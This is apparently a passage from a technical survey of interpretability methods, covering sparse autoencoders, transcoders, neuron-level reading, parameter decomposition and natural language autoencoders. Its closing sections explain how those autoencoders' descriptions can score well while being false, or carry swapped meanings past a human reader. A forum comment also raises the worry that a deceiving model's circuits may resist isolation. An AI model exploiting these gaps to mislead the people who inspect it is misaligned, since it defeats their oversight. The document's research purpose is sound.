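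One weakness of the comparison is that deeper SAEs had more dead features, meaning ones that stayed inactive over 1.5 million inputs. The scores therefore cover different portions of each SAE's features, and the missing ones might have been harder to describe. The deeper SAEs also had more parameters.

Even so, the result is surprising if SAEs work only because networks store features as directions, since one might then expect extra layers to scramble the features. Perhaps any method that must describe activations with a few active features produces categories that people find natural, regardless of how the target model uses them.

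Depth also has a drawback that the scores don't measure. A feature's strength passes through further nonlinear layers before it affects the reconstructed activation, so the feature no longer has a fixed direction. This makes it harder to see how the feature connects to earlier and later parts of the target model, though people can still study which texts activate it.

Description scores can't show that a feature is faithful, because they compare a tool's output with a text and never test what the target model does. An encoder might combine scattered clues in the activation to detect French legal documents. The description "French legal documents" would then score perfectly, even if the target model never combined those clues. Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims that someone might make about a feature:

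1. The activation contains some information about it.
2. A stated kind of function can read it accurately.
3. The tool has found the feature's actual direction.
4. The target model behaves the same when the rebuilt activation replaces the original.
5. Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed route.
6. An account based on the feature predicts the results of new experiments.

A good description score supports the first claim but gives little evidence for the others. Shi and colleagues also cite an experiment with SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, including descriptions. SAEs can also score well on untrained networks.

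### Letting features multiply

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the standard encoder and add interactions to the decoder. Their motivating example is the word "Starbucks". An additive decoder can represent it with a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature, but then it can't distinguish the company from a text that happens to mention stars and coffee. Or it can use a separate "Starbucks" feature, which hides the connection to the other two. PolySAE can instead keep the two features and add a further direction when both are active:

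x̂ = c + Σᵢ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σᵢⱼₖ zᵢzⱼzₖgᵢⱼₖ

The first sum is the ordinary decoder. The second contains a direction bᵢⱼ for each pair of features, and the third contains a direction gᵢⱼₖ for each triple. λ₂ and λ₃ are trained parameters. If both are zero, PolySAE is a standard SAE.

Learning all these directions separately is impossible in practice. The SAE for GPT-2 small has 16,384 features, which form about 134 million pairs. Each direction has 768 numbers, so the pairs alone would need more than 100 billion. PolySAE avoids this by mixing the features first. It computes 768 weighted sums of the feature strengths, u₁ to u₇₆₈, and uses the first 64 for interactions:

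x̂ = c + C₁u + λ₂C₂(u₁², …, u₆₄²) + λ₃C₃(u₁³, …, u₆₄³)

Squaring a weighted sum produces products of features. If u₁ is 0.6 × star + 0.5 × coffee, then u₁² is 0.36 × star² + 0.6 × star × coffee + 0.25 × coffee². The middle term is the interaction. Cubing produces products of three features in the same way. The matrix C₂ has one column for each of the 64 squares, so every pair's direction is some mixture of the same 64 directions. Mathematicians call this a *low-rank* constraint. Training also keeps the weights in the 64 sums at right angles to each other, so that the sums don't duplicate one another. The extra terms make the SAE only about 3% larger. (James Oldfield, who helped develop the polynomial probe, also worked on PolySAE, and both use powers of weighted sums.)

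A PolySAE feature doesn't have one fixed direction. Raising zᵢ slightly changes the rebuilt activation along

aᵢ + 2λ₂ Σⱼ zⱼbᵢⱼ + 3λ₃ Σⱼₖ zⱼzₖgᵢⱼₖ

which depends on the strengths of all the active features. "Star" pushes in one direction in an article about astronomy and in another in an article about coffee.

### Better features without a better fit

Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAEs and standard SAEs on four language models with up to two billion parameters, using three sparsity rules for each. For each of six classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language, they chose the single feature that best separated the classes and measured how well it classified texts. The average F1 score was about 8 points higher with PolySAE. The gain was largest for GPT-2 small (about 12 points) and smallest for Gemma 2 2B, the largest model (about 3). With five features instead of one,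 the average gain fell to between 5 and 6 points, and the standard SAE scored 7 points higher in one Gemma comparison.

The classifiers used only the feature strengths, which come from the same kind of encoder in both SAEs. The higher scores therefore show that training with the new decoder led the encoder to learn more useful features. They aren't direct evidence that the target model combines features the way the interaction terms do.

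If networks build activations by multiplying features, a decoder that can multiply should rebuild them more accurately. But PolySAE's error was higher than the standard SAE's in seven of the twelve comparisons, lower in three and equal in two. The differences were small, and replacing the original activations with the rebuilt ones affected the language models about equally for both SAEs. Since PolySAE can imitate any standard SAE, training evidently didn't always find its best setting, so the test doesn't rule out that networks multiply features.

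Koromilas and colleagues also asked whether the interaction terms merely reflect which features appear together. In GPT-2 small, the correlation between a pair's interaction strength and how often both features were active was 0.06. In a standard SAE, the covariance of feature strengths had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence. This is expected, because the covariance of two rarely active features depends mostly on how often they are active together. The 0.06 correlation shows that the interaction terms don't merely reflect co-occurrence, but randomly chosen interaction weights would also have a correlation near zero.

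GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 pairs of features on how well their interaction matched the concept that the two features would suggest. About 12% scored above 0.9. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the same rater would score unrelated pairs. The hand-picked examples are persuasive, such as "genetic" and "mod" combining in "genetically-modified trees".

A steering experiment tested 27 such concepts in 324 combinations of concept and prompt. Adding PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil" made GPT-2 name the Keystone XL pipeline, while adding the standard SAE's directions made it name the Trans Mountain pipeline. PolySAE's directions made the intended word more likely than it was without steering in 71% of cases, and worked better than the standard SAE's for 21 of the 27 concepts. But the experiment added only the ordinary directions, aᵢ + aⱼ, and left out the interaction term,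 so it supports only the first of the equation's three sums.

### How much there is to read

The deep SAEs have 128 active features, so with an additive decoder a reader has 128 contributions to inspect for a single word. A decoder with interactions adds 8,128 pairs and 341,376 triples. Koromilas and colleagues used 64 active features, which still form 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples.

A pair in PolySAE is simpler than one in an EBM because it is always a product of two strengths times one direction, while an EBM pair needs a heat map with thousands of cells. But PolySAE has far more pairs to read. The pneumonia model kept only 10, and PolySAE has no similar selection step. Among the 10,000 most active features, 292,361 pairs had more than a negligible interaction, and reading each for a minute would take over two years of full-time work. The low-rank form gives a shorter list of 64 squares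 and 64 cubes, but each is a mixture of up to 16,384 features, which makes it harder to understand than a single pair.

PolySAE's terms can also be as ambiguous as an EBM's, but purification, which moves every effect into the simplest term that can express it, would change little for rare and unrelated features. In the earlier example, the product of two yes-or-no variables contained separate effects of 0.5 because each variable was 1 in half of all cases. A typical PolySAE feature is active on 0.4% of words (64/16,384), so the separate effect would be about 0.004.

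Suppose two features are related, so that "York" is active only when "New" is, and both have strength 1 whenever they are active. Their product then always equals the strength of "York", so the decoder could store the meaning of "New York" in the direction for the pair or in the direction for "York" alone, with the same result on every text. The first version would show a strong interaction and the second would show none. EBM training favours the simpler version, whereas PolySAE trains all its terms together. A purification step weighted by how often features appear together would therefore be sensible before anyone interprets the pairs. It would still need a rule for choosing between equally good versions when one feature is active only together with another.

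Dooms and Gauderis proposed the *bilinear autoencoder* in 2025. As Koromilas and colleagues explain, it models interactions between pairs of neurons in the activation, while PolySAE models interactions between pairs of learned features. A feature that depends on products of neurons can capture curved patterns that a weighted sum would miss, but like a quadratic probe, it could also compute comparisons that the target model never computes. PolySAE's encoder is too simple to do this, so the interactions in PolySAE affect only how it rebuilds the activation from its features.

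### Transcoders

SAEs describe activations but not the computation that leads from one activation to the next. In a transformer, much of that computation happens in MLP blocks. Each block reads a running total, passes it through thousands of neurons and adds the result back. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that an SAE feature usually combines very many of these neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing a feature through an MLP block can therefore involve too many neurons for anyone to follow.

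A *transcoder* has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to produce an MLP block's output from the block's input, using a few active features. Researchers can then read it in place of the block. If an earlier feature has strength z and output direction d, and a later feature has input direction e, the earlier feature directly contributes z × (d · e) to the later one. The product d · e depends only on the transcoders' weights and is the same for every text, so researchers can list the connections without running the model.

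The transcoder stands in for one block of the target model, so these connections hold in the model only as far as the transcoder matches that block. Shi and colleagues add that the formula applies only when the later feature is already active, and that it doesn't explain how the model moves information between words. Results conflict on how well transcoders fit. Dunefsky and colleagues found that they matched or beat SAEs on three small models, while Google's Gemma Scope project found them worse than SAEs at all six layers it compared in Gemma 2 2B.

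### The return to neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed unreadable. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in a vision model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called *polysemantic*. But Arora and colleagues found that a language model's neurons can explain its behaviour as sparsely as SAE features do, and several groups have since made a stronger case for reading neurons directly.

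In most current language models, an MLP neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function to it, and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. This product scales a fixed output direction. A neuron's activation therefore depends on its input in a more complicated way than an SAE feature's does, but its effect on the output is equally simple. The multiplication is part of the target model, so the interpretability tool can't have introduced it.

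Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested neurons as a replacement for transcoders. They kept only the few dozen most active neurons for each word and switched off the rest, which worked badly by itself. They then trained one linear function to correct the block's output. After this correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, although the block's output was still less accurate than with transcoders. They infer that some of what transcoders reproduce doesn't affect the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because they also trained the linear function to preserve the model's predictions, while standard transcoders are trained only to match the block's output.

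They also found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. In the later layers of many of the 13 transcoders they examined, such copies accounted for about half of all feature activity or more. To test which features are stable, they trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point and looked for features that appeared in both:

| Features in the transcoder | Found in both runs | Found in both and close to a neuron |
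| --- | --- | --- |
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

A transcoder with a million features has only about 22,000 stable ones, close to the MLP block's 20,480 neurons if positive and negative activations count separately. The remaining features also seem to capture less of what the block computes. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the transcoder and the original block respond to small changes in the input. The similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, the same for the features that copy neurons alone, and 0.05 for all the other features.

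Transcoders do pick out some phrases that individual neurons don't. For three-quarters of 1,500 two-word phrases, a transcoder had a feature that responded most strongly to that phrase, while almost no neuron did. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the target model represents these phrases separately.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from a vision model whose last layer had almost no readable neurons. Later changes in architecture made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

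A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), describes language-model neurons as sparse, easy to describe and predictable. In one model, keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons for each word increased the prediction loss by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) objects that the sparsity figures come from a single model, and repeats the measurement on 23 other models or variants of different sizes. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for the same small increase in loss fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed for each word rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has so many more neurons. Even if each neuron is readable, following a larger model's computation means reading more of them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*,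 the forum writer testingthewaters (2026) adds that outsiders can't tell whether the findings apply to companies' models with unpublished designs.

The cat-and-car problem may matter less if people look at what a neuron adds to the model's computation instead of what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John the Evangelist. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. They usually had to change many neurons to change a fact the model recalled, though most of those neurons had some recognisable connection to the fact.

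Neurons are also useful in practice without any further training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by their descriptions and by what they add to the output. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Choosing them still required a language model or an automated search, because hundreds of thousands of neurons are too many to read by hand.

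## Splitting a network's weights with a learned importance predictor

Like methods that read neurons directly, *parameter decomposition* works with parts of the target model, but it looks for parts that match single computations better than neurons do. It splits the weight matrices into smaller matrices that add up to the originals, aiming for each input to need only a few of them. A second trained model predicts which ones an input needs. In the latest version, this predictor is about eight times as large as the target model.

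### Rank-one pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of *rank-one* matrices, the simplest kind there is:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

When W acts on an activation a, piece i computes the weighted sum vᵢ · a, multiplies the list uᵢ by that number, and adds the result to the output. Each piece therefore responds to one direction in the input, vᵢ, and adds to the output along one direction, uᵢ.

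Consider a matrix that turns three inputs into two outputs:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First output | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Second output | 0 | 1 | −1 |

We can split W by rows into two pieces, one for each output, or by columns into three, one for each input. The piece for the third column has v = (0, 0, 1) and u = (−1, −1). In both splits, the pieces add up to exactly W.

Suppose only one input is active at a time. If x₃ is 2, the output is (−2, −2). The row split needs both of its pieces to produce this, while the column split needs only its third. If x₁ or x₂ is active, either split needs one piece. The column split therefore needs only one piece for any of these inputs, although it has more pieces in total. Allowing more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns lets the method separate computations that share the same few numbers, as happens in superposition.

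### Removing random amounts

A piece's *causal importance* g on a given input is a number between 0 and 1. If g is 0, we can remove any amount of the piece without changing the network's output. If g is 1, we have to keep the whole piece.

To test a set of importances, training draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each piece and multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r

This multiplier, the *mask*, always lies between g and 1. In the example, the correct importances for the input (2, 0, 0) are 1, 0 and 0. The masks might then be 1, 0.3 and 0.8, which changes the matrix but leaves the output at (2, 0). If the first piece had an importance of 0.5, its mask might be 0.6, and the output would fall to (1.2, 0).

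Training adjusts the pieces and the importances together to reduce three kinds of loss:

1. The faithfulness loss is the average squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces.
2. The reconstruction losses measure how far the network's output moves when masked pieces replace its matrices, either all at once or one matrix at a time.
3. The minimality loss adds up the importances, each raised to some power p.

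Without the minimality loss, training could set every importance to 1 and reproduce the network perfectly without explaining anything. The faithfulness loss depends only on the weights, so it can't distinguish the row split from the column split.

### A predictor that fits on a graph

A trained function predicts the importances, because measuring them directly would require trying too many combinations of masks on every input. In the 2025 method, each piece has its own small neural network, usually with 16 hidden neurons and 49 adjustable numbers. The network's only input is the weighted sum v · a, and its output is the predicted importance, limited to between 0 and 1.

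Each of these networks takes a single number, so we can plot everything it does, just like a shape function in an additive model. For the third column's piece, v · a is x₃, so the graph would show at which values of x₃ the piece starts to count. Readers could use it to see why the tool had listed the piece.

The method worked well on small networks whose correct decomposition was known. One network compresses five features into two numbers. Of the 20 available pieces, five matched the columns of its matrix almost perfectly and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. Another network processes 100 features with 50 neurons. Its input matrix split into 100 pieces, one for each feature, but the 50 pieces of its output matrix were active together on every input, like a single block.

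In the forum discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a commenter objected that the output matrix was the interesting part and the method had revealed nothing about it, and expected the same failure with the output matrices of real language models. A co-author replied that this network uses the matrix as one overall linear map, so a single block is the right description, but agreed that the network was a poorer test than the team had hoped. In later work on a language model, output matrices did split into specialised pieces, which supports the co-author's first point.

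### From one number to every activation

Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) expected larger models to need more expressive predictors. For example, later layers can cancel what a piece writes, and v · a contains no information about whether they do.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) gives another reason not to predict importance from a single number. In the text "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the two occurrences of "bank" can produce the same v · a. A predictor whose only input is v · a must then assign them the same importance, although the second probably matters more for what follows "manager". Christensen and Smith therefore added a small attention network, which lets the prediction for one word depend on the others.

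Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, went much further and replaced all the separate predictors with one shared network. Their target model is a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They decomposed 24 of its matrices, which contain about 28 million of those parameters. For each token (a word or part of a word), the predictor works as follows:

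1. It takes the activations entering all 24 matrices, rescales each one to a standard size, and joins them into a list of 27,648 numbers.
2. A matrix compresses this list to 2,048 numbers.
3. Eight transformer layers process the result, each with 16 attention heads and an MLP block of 8,192 neurons. Attention runs in both directions, so the importances for one token can depend on later tokens as well as earlier ones.
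4. A final matrix produces 38,912 numbers, one for each available piece, and a function limits them to the range from 0 to 1.

These dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, roughly 19 times as many as in the matrices being decomposed. Looking ahead makes sense because a piece's effect on one token may matter only for a prediction several tokens later.

The importance of a single piece can now depend on 27,648 numbers for each of up to 512 tokens, or about 14 million numbers. No graph can show such a function. We could plot how the importance changes as we vary one number, but the plot would hold only for the text we used. We also can't study the predictor for one piece separately, because the same eight layers produce all the importances. To explain why the tool lists a piece as important, we would have to interpret the predictor network, which nobody has done.

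### Does the opaque predictor matter?

A familiar worry about sparse autoencoders is that a very expressive function may find features the target model doesn't represent. In an appendix, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) suggest that their own method is different, since in theory it should work with any way of predicting importances. They don't explain why, but the reason may be how importance is defined. A piece's importance depends on what happens when we remove it, so we can check a prediction by running the target model without that piece. We have no such check for the strength of a sparse autoencoder's feature, because it is defined as whatever the encoder outputs.

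How much this helps depends on how thoroughly we check. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) describe a fake decomposition that passes the easiest tests. It has one piece for each training text, which makes the network give the right output on that text and is marked as important only there. One more piece, never marked as important, makes the pieces add up to the network's real weights. Running only the important piece gives the right output on every training text. But the decomposition is a lookup table, much like the alignment map that can match any network to any algorithm.

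Requiring the pieces to add up to the real weights therefore offers little protection by itself. Christensen and Smith found a related problem when they decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences. Training could write new computation into pieces that those sentences didn't otherwise need.

The lookup table fails once the masks partly switch on pieces for other texts, because those pieces interfere with the output. The method therefore requires the output to stay the same whichever combination of unimportant pieces is removed. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a number and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the number unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both must count as important.

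Random masks are a weak test of this requirement. If 100 supposedly unimportant pieces each change a score by 0.1, half of them upwards and half downwards, the changes mostly cancel under random masks and the score typically moves by about 0.3. But removing exactly the 50 pieces that lower the score raises it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) found that decompositions trained only with random masks could break down completely when masks were chosen this way, so they added *adversarial ablation*. At each training step, a second optimiser first adjusts the masks to make the output as wrong as possible, and then the pieces and the predictor are updated to reduce the error. The method's name, *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), comes from this step.

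These tests can expose a predictor that leaves out a necessary piece, since removing that piece changes the output. If the predictor includes an unnecessary piece, however, no ablation fails, and only the minimality loss pushes the piece's importance down. If the output changes only when two pieces are both missing, a list with either one passes every test, and which one is listed depends on the predictor. The tests also cover only the inputs they are run on. With a plotted predictor, we could read off when a piece will matter on untried inputs, but with the shared network we have to run it to find out.

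For a single prompt, researchers can do without the predictor by keeping the pieces fixed and searching directly for the smallest set of importances that preserves one prediction, as Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) did in their case studies. But the predictor has still shaped the pieces, because training adjusted both together.

### Results on the 67-million-parameter model

At the end of training, 9,972 of the 38,912 available pieces were in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. Many pieces have a recognisable role. One is important on the word "it", another on conjunctions such as "and" and "or", and several on the first character of an emoticon.

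The pieces also describe attention layers, which are difficult for transcoders and similar methods. Most language models have attention heads that attend mainly to the previous token. In this model, two pieces in the second layer produce much of that behaviour, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix. They spread across several heads, so studying the heads one by one would have split up a single mechanism. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query pieces had little effect.

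The decomposed model predicts text somewhat worse than the original, which has a prediction loss of 2.71. The loss is 2.72 with all the pieces fully on and 2.84 with random masks. Keeping only the pieces with an importance above zero gives a loss of 2.94, about as good as the original model was after 12% of its training, so the dropped pieces evidently still contribute something.

Adversarial masks show this more clearly. The table shows how much the masked model's predictions differ from the original model's (measured by KL divergence, which is 0 if they are identical), by how long the optimiser searches for harmful masks.

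| Search steps | Difference from the original model |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, giving every possible token the same probability would produce a difference of at most about 10.8. A long enough search can therefore make the model far worse than uninformed guessing by removing only parts that the predictor marked as unimportant.

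Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) don't think a decomposition should survive every search. In the example with 100 pieces, the small changes could be random interference between computations that the network isn't using, and listing all 100 as important would be unhelpful. To make such noise harder to exploit, they evaluate each set of masks on a whole batch of texts, so the same masks have to do damage across many texts. They suspect that much more robustness is achievable but can't say how much is enough, so for now "unimportant" means that a piece survived a search of a certain strength.

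Another test repeats the decomposition from a different random start and matches each piece to its closest counterpart. The average similarity was 0.48 for the directions that pieces write to and 0.52 for those they read from, where 1 is a perfect match and untrained pieces score about 0.13. With their usual training, per-layer transcoders reached 0.81 and transcoders that write to several layers reached 0.61. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. That is possible, just as equally accurate additive models can have different graphs, but a piece found in one run is then weak evidence of a unit that the network itself uses.

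### Six pieces or 150

After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. A search for the smallest set of pieces that preserves this prediction when all the others are switched off finds six. They form two short paths. One carries information about female gender from "princess" to "lost", and the other detects that "lost" is a verb and raises the probability of a pronoun.

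With only those six pieces on, the probability of "her" is 0.895, higher than in the full model. But when adversarial masks partly switch on the other pieces, the probability drops below 0.0005. The six pieces can produce the answer on their own but don't suppress other parts of the network that would produce different answers.

Including adversarial masks in the search gives a set of 150 pieces. The probability then falls less under adversarial masks, but it still drops to 0.443, so even this set is incomplete. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) mainly follow the same two paths rather than trying to explain all 150 pieces. Removing one piece of the gender path from the full model changes the top prediction to "his", which independently supports their account of that path.

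A second case shows that running the listed pieces alone can be misleading. After "< u , v", the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing certain pieces of the second attention layer from the full model cuts this to 0.015. When the researchers removed the matching pieces from a 158-piece explanation and kept everything outside it switched off, the probability stayed at about 1. It fell to 0.021, close to the full model's result, only with adversarial masks. Many methods for finding circuits keep a chosen set of parts and switch off the rest, so their small, readable circuits may have the same weakness.

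### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) also replaced all four of the model's MLP blocks at once, either with selected pieces or transcoders. For the same number of active parts, the pieces increased the prediction loss less than transcoders trained the usual way did. This held for three ways of counting active parts, but none included the predictor that selects the pieces, which is much more complex than a transcoder's one-layer encoder.

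The comparison also favoured the pieces in another way, because their training aims to preserve the model's final output, which standard transcoder training doesn't. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, the pieces lost their overall lead. The transcoders had a different weakness. Some learned from the original model's activations, and others from activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. Each kind did badly under the other's conditions:

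| Method | Loss increase under training conditions | Loss increase under the other conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |

VPD's increase was between 0.32 and 0.42 under both conditions. Transcoders trained with earlier errors had apparently learned to compensate for them, which improves the final prediction but is not something the original block does. VPD's stability is better evidence of faithfulness than a low loss under one set of conditions.

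When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use also stayed nearly constant, at 6,500 to 7,000 (counted slightly differently). Transcoders given more features used nearly all of them, often splitting one feature into several narrower ones.

### Editing a piece by hand

If a piece does what its description suggests, people should be able to change the model's behavior by editing that piece. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) took a piece that reads the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and replaced its write direction with one that makes the letter "o" more likely. The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

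They compared this edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds a small trained matrix to an existing one. With 10 training examples, LoRA caused fewer unwanted changes near the emoticons than the hand edit, but more in the rest of the text. With 947 examples, it caused fewer in both places. They acknowledge that they picked a task for which the model had a few clearly specialised pieces.

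The edit shows that the piece's read direction detects emoticons, but it discards the original write direction, so it reveals little about what the piece normally does. A good linear probe for emoticons might have worked just as well. The researchers also relied on the opaque predictor to evaluate the edit. They measured the intended effect at tokens where the predictor marked the piece as important, and side effects at tokens where it didn't.

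*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* describes a hackathon project that used the same decomposition for ordinary training. Performance improved when the author trained only a single piece whose description mentioned only German. This one exploratory case suggests that the descriptions can help people decide which pieces to train.

### Circuits that are always on

In the forum discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a commenter questioned whether the most important computations are sparse enough for VPD, which looks for pieces needed on few tokens. If a model were deceiving people, the circuits responsible might be active on a large share of tokens, especially after further training had reinforced them.

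One of the authors pointed out that the method can find pieces that nearly every token uses, such as the two behind the previous-token behaviour, which are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. But the author agreed that the method would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if all of them were active on every token. If the circuits were active on most tokens but not all, they should be separable in theory, because splitting them would lower the training loss. The author didn't know whether training would split them in practice.

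Even a correct list of pieces doesn't show how they combine. Several pieces can feed the same MLP neuron, and because the neuron is nonlinear, the effect of each piece depends on the others. In their case studies, Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) draw graphs that summarise each connection between two pieces as a single number, which applies only to the prompt being studied. They call these graphs incomplete explanations because nobody could compute the model's output from them. They also have no general measure of how simple a piece is.

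They expect larger target models to need a larger predictor, and suggest that more sophisticated designs might predict importances more accurately. Either change would make the predictor harder to understand, so confidence in its lists would depend even more on the ablation tests.

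## Language models that describe another model's activations

The importance predictor for pieces of weight matrices was eight times as large as its target, a small research model. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can target a commercial language model, and it consists of two more language models made from copies of that target, both too complex to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the one that writes the descriptions a black box and acknowledge that nobody can trace a sentence back to a particular part of the activation. The descriptions are in ordinary English, which makes them far easier to read than a list of features and may also make them easier to believe.

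### From activation to text and back

The *verbalizer* is the copy that writes the descriptions. The *reconstructor*, which rebuilds activations from them, has only the layers up to the one that the activation comes from. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run a text through the target model and save the activation h for one word, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. Insert h into the verbalizer's prompt, where the numbers for a word would normally go. The rest of the prompt asks for four or five short snippets describing it.
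3. Let the verbalizer write several alternative descriptions.
4. Give each description to the reconstructor, which receives neither the text nor h. A trained linear function turns its last activation into an estimate, ĥ.
5. Reward each description with −‖h − ĥ‖², so that closer estimates earn more.
6. Adjust the verbalizer to make the better descriptions more likely, and adjust the reconstructor to bring its estimates closer to h. The target model stays fixed.

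Plain copies of the target model can't do this at first, because they have never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read many texts and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer first learned to produce these guesses from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the guesses. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to this early style. In some early runs without this preparation, the descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

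The usual measure of quality is the fraction of variance explained. It is 0 if the estimates are no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 if they are perfect. The first stage typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. For a target with 27 billion parameters, the main training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every word of a long transcript is impractical.

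Other researchers train language models to answer questions about activations, such as what language a text is in. These *activation oracles* learn from questions with known answers, which NLA training doesn't require. An oracle is useful for a specific question, but the question can suggest an answer. If a researcher asks whether the target model represents a user as Russian, the oracle may guess, so an NLA description that mentions Russian unprompted is better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their own oracles' scores by about 10%.

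### How a false description can score well

Suppose an activation has only three numbers. The first is 10 if the text is about ferries, the second is 6 if a time of day comes next, and the third is 1 for evening and −1 for morning. The text is a timetable that breaks off after "the last ferry of the evening leaves at", so the activation is (10, 6, 1). The verbalizer outputs: "A ferry timetable. It describes the first boat of the morning. A time comes next."

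The reconstructor turns this description into (10, 6, −1), which has a squared error of 4. If the average activation is (0, 0, 0), guessing the average gives an error of 137, so the description removes 97% of that error. Leaving out the false sentence would remove 99%, and correcting it would remove all of it. The topic accounts for nearly all of the reward, and the false detail lowers it by only three percentage points. Training could easily fail to correct such a small error when real reconstructions miss 20–40% of the variance. If the description also gave the captain's name, which none of the three numbers represents, the score would be the same for any name.

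The false detail could also carry information between the two models. If the verbalizer wrote "morning" for every evening timetable and "evening" for every morning one, the reconstructor would learn to turn "morning" into 1, the value for evening timetables. The score would be perfect even though every description would be wrong about the time.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves more generally that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that people will learn the truth from the descriptions. If someone consistently swaps the meanings of words in every description, and the reconstructor undoes the swap, all reconstruction scores stay the same. But a person who reads the words in their ordinary sense now reads different claims.

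A description can also be right about the text but wrong about what the model is doing. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a description with two claims. The first, that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", may be enough to identify it. The second, that the model is deciding to soften bad news, is the explanation, but if the reconstructor doesn't use it, removing it wouldn't change the score. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed activation.

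Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the reconstruction score somewhat favours true claims. Deleting true claims from descriptions harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the pattern was noisy. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld argue that the score therefore rewards closeness to the text, and that true claims do well because they are usually the closest. They also point out that the test covered only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was doing.

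### How often the descriptions are wrong

Made-up details in these descriptions are called *confabulations*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they were common and that their rate stayed roughly flat during training. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, their NLA named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. General claims were more reliable. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that 64% of the claims the NLA of Claude Opus 4.6 made about themes were right, compared with 28% of those about people or things and 24% of those about details.

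Smaller open models have given worse results. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, had a language model split descriptions into single claims and check each one against the text the target model had read. For four NLAs released by Anthropic, 76% to 93% of claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. When they trained their own three NLAs, confabulations and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The correlation between reconstruction quality and an index of these faults was 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 for the three target models.

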